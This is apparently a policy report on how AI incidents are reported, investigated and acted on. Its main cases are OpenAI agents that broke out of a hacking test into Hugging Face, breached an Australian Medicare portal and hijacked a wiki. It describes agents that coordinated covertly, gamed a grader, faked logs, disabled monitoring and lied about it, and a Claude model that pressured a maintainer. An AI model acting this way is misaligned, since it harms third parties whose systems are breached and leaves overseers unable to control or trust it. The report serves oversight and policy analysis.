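Aviation deals with these problems by having both a mandatory reporting system and a voluntary one. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The board investigates and publishes the probable cause, and federal law bars people from using its report as evidence in a suit for damages. Pilots can also report near misses, such as almost landing on an occupied runway, to a voluntary system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA isn't the regulator, and it removes names before sharing reports. If a pilot files within ten days, the regulator will generally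 waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to be candid. But they choose what to report, so NASA's database can't show how often a problem occurs.

AI companies would be harder to supervise this way. An air accident leaves wreckage and radar records, but an incident on a company's own computers may leave no trace outside its logs, so a regulator might never learn that a report was missing. People who report to NASA are usually protecting a licence, whereas an AI company must also consider investors, customers and possible lawsuits, so waiving a fine might not be enough to persuade it to report.

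### The reporting laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | Closely follows California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
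| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

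California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the 24-hour reports go to law enforcement. New York's deadline of 72 hours is much shorter than California's. However, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the 72 hours as starting when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to decide could still report on time.

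Incident reports under the American state laws can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. New York requires the same four things, according to IRMI. The EU Code calls for the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any related pattern of near misses.

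The public will see little of what California collects. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. State legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

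California has not yet published a count of incidents. The emergency services office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no reports filed.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store, and they began leaving messages for one another there.

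The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and this search led them out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

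OpenAI's technical report, from August, shows who knew about the agents' behaviour and when:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the messages; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
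| 5 July | Agents turn out to have taken administrator control of the software store | Responders, who take the store offline; leaders responsible for incident response don't see the significance of the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public, who don't know the culprit |
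| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as its customer, whether OpenAI's own data is affected | |
| 20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack | Everyone |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but reaching that understanding took a long time. A duty to report would not by itself have sped this up, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report about Hugging Face until 20 July. But such a duty might have helped earlier, because explaining the 5 July compromise to someone outside the company would probably have required a senior person to ask what the agents were doing in the store before letting the tests resume.

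The quick disclosure is also weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because Hugging Face would probably have identified the attacker anyway. By 20 July, its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

### What METR found, and with what access

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI, totalling six days, by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, about 1,300 records of individual agents' work that included their unedited reasoning, and interviews with nine researchers.

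METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's own report emphasises their search for answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

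METR also found that in about 7% of the records, agents had faked an entry about what they had done. These were small experiments and easy to spot. But they are a warning that investigators in any reporting system may have to work from records that the agents under investigation have altered.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the earlier activity in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The history of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

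METR also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The records were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model powered the other 5% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it.

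OpenAI could redact anything non-public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, as it does for how the main model was trained and used. As with its Frontier Risk Report, METR admits that concern for its relations with companies affected how it wrote the report, though it stands by its conclusions. In this case, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have had this worry.

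On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the work but criticised its terms. One said the team was "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. Another proposed a law requiring companies to accept an independent investigation once an incident reaches a set severity. METR had already suggested that companies log incidents systematically and that outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

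### Which deadlines the attack would have triggered

The attack probably triggered no reporting deadline in California. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains that three of the law's four kinds of incident plainly don't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

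The remaining kind of incident involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents tried to deceive a grader and got around OpenAI's controls. But the law counts deception only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exemption for tests may not apply. LawAI still thinks it is far from clear that the attack meets the whole definition.

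New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Code comes closest to requiring a report, because it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. It is uncertain how far this rule applies to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell in Europe.

Suppose all three had applied. The dates would have depended heavily on which event started the clock:

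| Rule | If discovery of the 5 July compromise counted | If only the link to Hugging Face on 20 July counted |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code, 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July came before every date in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the two shorter deadlines fall before 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began. A report filed by either deadline could have prevented the attack only if the agency had read it at once and asked OpenAI to stop the tests. A 15-day report would have arrived a week after the attack ended.

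In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to reach models still in training or evaluation, for incidents that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover the compromise of 5 July, when the agents had taken over only OpenAI's own systems. The amendment would be more useful if it also covered agents that escape the developer's controls before they harm anyone else.

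### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and became a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. The state called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

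The suit relies partly on material that OpenAI published voluntarily. Bonta cited the company's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose such findings.

Bonta could answer that the state is suing over the conduct, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by confessing. Aviation law offers a compromise by keeping the accident board's report out of damages suits but letting victims prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could protect what a company tells a safety investigator while still letting courts obtain its logs and hear testimony from its staff.

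### OpenAI's other disclosures

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. One was a June breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which the Australian government heard about only in September.

Some of the delay may be innocent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, and it couldn't have reported cases it hadn't yet found. But the Medicare breach shows why the affected party needs to know before the public does. An organization can't change its passwords or check its records if nobody tells it that an agent has been inside its systems.

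The strongest evidence of candour comes from incidents that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI had little to gain from publishing this, and the attorney general soon used the disclosure in court.

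Nobody can say how complete the list is. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That is 61 more than the list contains, but the two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid those cases. A shared definition would let outsiders compare the counts.

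### When the evaluator causes the incident

Outside evaluators cause incidents too. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers therefore have accounts from both the tester and the developer, which they lack for most incidents.

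The American laws don't settle who should report an event like this. SB 53 places its duty on developers, but here the institute ran the test and was the first able to see what happened. An evaluator could report to California through the channel open to the public, but it doesn't have to. It also has a motive to keep quiet, since a company might hesitate to give its next model to a team that let the last one attack a third party.

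Access agreements could close this gap by requiring evaluators to be as open about problems as they ask companies to be. The evaluator would have to tell the developer and anyone affected within a day or two, and publish an account once the danger has passed. The developer would have to give the evaluator the same notice if it found a related problem first.

### Sharing between companies

A company can also warn its competitors without telling the public. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and worrying new abilities. Members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

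Such a warning would have been useful in the spring of 2026. Several people told METR that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, and METR noted reports of the same behaviour in other companies' agents. If the first company to notice had told the others which kind of shared system to check, they could have looked for the behaviour within days. The Forum's exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone sent such a warning.

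Companies worry that talking to one another could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm customers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

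Incident warnings are much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on the pace of AI development. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. A warning that agents are escaping through a certain kind of software fits that description, as long as it leaves out commercial details such as the model's release date. Companies could send warnings through a neutral body that removes those details. Government guidance on AI incidents would remove companies' remaining excuse for not sharing warnings.

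### Employees who report

If a company doesn't report an incident, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

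LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out several gaps in the California law. The law protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Outside evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. It is also unclear what will happen after a report reaches the state.

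These limits would have mattered at OpenAI in May. If someone on the team that saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet had wanted to warn the state, this protection would have covered them only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour posed a catastrophic danger. Few people would have concluded that from some odd files in a software store. The autumn dismissals at OpenAI may have made its employees even more cautious.

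### Candour, selection and the evidence that would settle it

The public has so far learned more from voluntary disclosure than from compulsory reporting. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack runs to 37 pages and METR's to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A compulsory report to California would have been a few confidential lines. Voluntary disclosure can also spread, since Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI.

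But when companies choose which incidents to disclose, the published numbers can be misleading. Suppose one company has 40 incidents and publishes 20, while another has 100 and publishes five. The second is more dangerous and more secretive, but it will look four times as safe. Customers, investors and prosecutors may then punish the more honest company, which gives it a reason to publish less next year.

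Mandatory reporting seems most justified when an agent enters someone else's systems or escapes its developer's control, because those are the incidents where silence does the most harm. The developer should tell the affected party within days and a regulator soon after. For lesser events, a confidential near-miss reporting system modeled on NASA's would probably produce more useful reports than the threat of a fine, because a regulator couldn't easily tell when a company had failed to report something.

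To measure underreporting, outsiders need to separate incidents a company withholds from those it never notices. Embedded evaluators could search a company's logs for serious incidents without seeing its internal list, then compare their list with the company's. If the company had recorded 60 incidents, the evaluators had found 30, and 20 appeared on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 60 × 30 ÷ 20 = 90. The company would have missed about a third. If it had published only 15 of its 60, it would also have withheld three-quarters of the incidents it knew about. The true total would probably be higher than 90, because the company and the evaluators would both tend to find the obvious incidents.

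New York's law will provide another test from January 2027. The state could publish how many reports it receives, how soon after discovery each one arrives, and how many describe incidents that the company had already made public. If nearly all the incidents were already public, the law would be adding little beyond a deadline, but if most were new, voluntary disclosure would have been badly incomplete. A year with no reports would be hard to interpret, because the reporting threshold is so high that even another attack like the one on Hugging Face might not reach it.

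## Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?

An evaluator's report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, counted companies' responses to outside findings and found no adequate public response to 86% of the serious ones. Companies may have fixed much more than they have disclosed, but outsiders can't check undisclosed fixes. Anthropic has responded to criticism from METR, though mostly by revising its arguments rather than its models.

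### How the study counted responses

Casper and colleagues, who published the study through Harvard's Belfer Center, worked in four steps:

1. They took 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They kept 211 adverse findings. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of frontier developers' own safety frameworks.
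3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 findings met them.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it.

Only 25 of 179 findings (14%) had such a response. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had influenced government policy, and only one case involved binding action.

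Using the developers' own frameworks is a strength of the study, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its industry has said it takes seriously. But deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgement. A company might think one new filter rule is enough to deal with a jailbreak, and a researcher might disagree. Casper has also taken a public position on these questions by signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out the same day as the study. Having people with other views recode a sample of the findings would be a useful check.

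### Why a missing record isn't a missing repair

In 2025 OpenAI published only a summary of how it had dealt with UK AISI's vulnerability reports. Readers could therefore match few of the reports clearly to fixes, even if OpenAI had fixed every weakness.

Such gaps are common. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that reporting varies even within one company. A company may also keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers get around it, or it may not know about the problem. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover, or tell only one of the developers affected. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out.

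The 14% is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. If companies had quietly repaired a tenth of the other 154 problems, the true rate would be about 22%, and if they had repaired half, it would be 57%. The study's data are not enough to determine how many they quietly repaired.

Relying on published reports could bias the count in either direction. The count leaves out problems that an evaluator raised privately and the company fixed before anyone wrote about them, which makes companies look less responsive than they are. It also leaves out findings that a company kept from publication under its contract with the evaluator, which may include some of the most serious ones.

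When a company fixes a problem without saying so, the next evaluator still doesn't know which weaknesses to retest. Security is a good reason to withhold how a fix works, but usually not to hide that it was made. A company could state which finding it fixed, by what date, and that the person who reported it had confirmed the fix. The study is therefore fair criticism of companies' public records, though it can't show how many problems they left unfixed.

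### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in more detail how one company responds, because METR recorded how its objections changed as Anthropic revised the text.

The clearest example comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because the models couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. This argument is weaker if training has pushed a model to make its reasoning look innocent. When METR asked about this, Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

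In this case, METR's question clearly caused the correction. Over the whole review, which took about two months, METR's list of objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic resolved more objections than these totals suggest, because some on the final list were new.

Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 after METR sent it a draft of *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR sent the draft on 25 February and received the revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's argument focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, when they might also arise at other stages of training.

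METR's main objections remained. It thought that evaluation awareness might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. Anthropic could answer some other objections within a week by rewriting its argument, but these two would need new experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, which would improve safety more than a better-argued report would.

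Most of the revisions wouldn't count as responses in the Belfer Center study, which counted changes to models, safeguards or access. Companies may therefore be more responsive than the study suggests, but often in ways that don't change the model.

In May, METR examined Anthropic's case that its models were not close to automating research. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first said this was likely or already possible. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

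METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of safety. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when Anthropic followed up with them individually, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

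Anthropic planned to correct its account of the missing answer and make a smaller wording change. Before these corrections appeared, METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one without its objections on those two points. METR recommended that readers use the original review and promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions was good practice, but it would have been safer to wait for the corrections before withdrawing the objections.

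In both the March and May reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident. This was reasonable, but it meant that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion even where Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. For a model that a company uses only internally, METR would have no record of public use to rely on.

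### The threshold announcement

METR also objected in May that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. Anthropic's policy now covers both possibilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company sees or expects a doubling in its pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

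Anthropic's position on this threshold changed quickly in the weeks before it sold shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August risk report and its assessment of research speed at Anthropic |
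| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build |

Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that METR forced Anthropic to act. The day after METR's reports appeared, Cotra (2026) argued from them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Leaving "may imminently meet" in the prospectus would then have looked odd. Anthropic may also have known METR's conclusions before 5 November, because it had to decide what to redact.

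But Anthropic had its own reasons to make the change. It held the data METR was analysing, and its own estimates were already rising. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks earlier, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors about known risks.

Anthropic didn't adopt METR's finding, either. METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, thought they probably hadn't. Anthropic based its November decision on future models and its overall progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the timing or wording of the announcement, but the sequence of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Dated drafts of the decision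 from before and after Anthropic saw METR's conclusions would be much better evidence.

Anthropic also made only limited commitments when it announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company plans to record its critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, and systematically assess alignment. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own. As of 10 November, it was still working out the implications.

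### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

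A company that gives up a planned release clearly cares about safety findings, but it may act more readily on its own findings than on an outsider's. Its staff can test a model earlier, repeat a surprising result and explain it directly to the people who decide on the release. An outside evaluator with a week of access will often have a less certain result, and the company may have announced a release date by then.

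Outsiders may have contributed more to such decisions than companies say. If an evaluator's warning had led OpenAI to run the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, a company statement that mentioned only internal tests would leave out the evaluator's part. A study like Casper's, which requires explicit attribution, would then not count the decision as a result of outside evaluation. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Independently testing it for the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

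### The powers that evaluators lack

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American regulators show how these can work:

| Field | Response | Deadline | Verification and follow-up |
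|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A company that receives a warning letter explains how it will correct the violations | The Food and Drug Administration asks for a reply within 15 working days | The agency can inspect again, and normally closes the case only when satisfied |
| Nuclear energy | A plant's operator replies to a notice of violation with its corrective steps | The notice sets one, and the operator says when it will comply fully | Inspectors, some based at the plant, can check the work |
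| Transport | The Department of Transportation answers each safety recommendation from the accident board and gives reasons if it refuses | 90 days | The board publishes the status of its recommendations |
| Finance | An accounting firm fixes weaknesses that inspectors find in its quality controls | 12 months | The audit regulator publishes the criticism if the repairs are inadequate |

METR, Apollo Research and AI institutes that test models under voluntary agreements can ask for all of these things but can't require any of them. The higher audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would let auditors see much more, but a company could still decide not to act on their findings.

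Giving evaluators the power to order fixes would be premature. Drug inspectors apply detailed manufacturing rules, but researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is deceptive, so a company might have good reason to reject a finding.

The accident board is therefore a useful model. It can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it can expect a reasoned answer and tell the public what happened. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar process for AI, in which a company would have a defined opportunity after an evaluation to correct the problem or dispute the finding with reasons. A skilled panel would consider technical disputes.

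An accounting firm can keep criticism of its weaknesses private if it fixes them within a year, which gives it a reason to act quickly. A similar rule would help with AI security. A company could have 60 days to repair a dangerous jailbreak before evaluators publish it, as in coordinated disclosure.

### What a public register would settle

A public register could record every serious finding, the company's reply and any repair. One entry might read like this:

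| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A universal jailbreak defeats a model's biology safeguards |
| Reported to the company | 3 March |
| Company's reply | Accepted on 10 March |
| Repair | New filter in use from 24 March |
| Retest by the finder | 2 April: the old attack fails, but a variant works after 12 hours |
| Status | Open |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes giving the full record to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of the result, the scope of the evaluation and its limitations. A register could divide information the same way, so the public wouldn't need to see the attack itself.

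After a year or two, anyone could use the register to calculate what share of accepted findings each company had fixed, how long the fixes took and how many held up when retested. A company that fixes problems quietly would finally get credit for it. The register would also need to record when the company first knew of each problem, to show whether the outsider had told it anything new.

Researchers could test the 86% figure without waiting for a register. They could draw 30 of the 154 unanswered findings at random, ask the companies for confidential evidence of any repair, and have the original evaluators retest the models. If 24 of the 30 had been fixed, the repair rate among the 154 would probably lie between about 63% and 90%, and the main failure would be in record-keeping. If only three had been fixed, companies would have been ignoring most of what outsiders told them.

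## Can safety cooperation cross national borders?

AI incidents and models cross borders easily. An American company's agent can break into an Australian government website, and anyone in the world can download a Chinese model. Allied governments already test models together and share their methods. The United States and China cooperate much less. In September 2026 they agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but by mid-November they hadn't said publicly which incidents would count.

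### What stands in the way

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export. Publicly available information is generally exempt. An American researcher can therefore publish a test method, but might want legal advice before explaining an unpublished one to a Chinese colleague. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

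Chip controls also limit who can repeat a test that needs a lot of computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organizations rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese institute might not have enough computing power to check an American result.

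Secrecy is a separate problem, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that would help someone build one. Close allies can share such tests under existing intelligence agreements. Rivals would probably share only their conclusions, which are of little use to a government that doesn't trust the tester.

Governments also distrust each other's evaluators, because an evaluator with white-box access might copy the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The protections they propose include contracts, but these would be hard to enforce against someone working for a hostile state.

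Differences in law and language make results harder to compare. A developer may have to describe one incident under several legal definitions, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu. If a company's agent harms someone abroad, the company may also have no obvious office to report it to, as Australia found in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

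Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, make it possible to divide up the delay:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
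| From the email until the prime minister's office, senior cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until a week later, according to the *Guardian* timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

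Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

A cross-border channel would not have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach. It could have shortened the other two if OpenAI had been required to send early findings to an office that answers at any hour. Nobody had set up such a channel, and political hostility wasn't the reason, since Australia is a close US ally with its own AI institute.

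Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to promptly notify others that a nuclear accident may affect them, and to tell them the accident's time, location and nature. An AI version would work only if companies first reported incidents to their own governments.

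A channel is also useless if the company chooses not to disclose an incident. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks.

### Testing among allies

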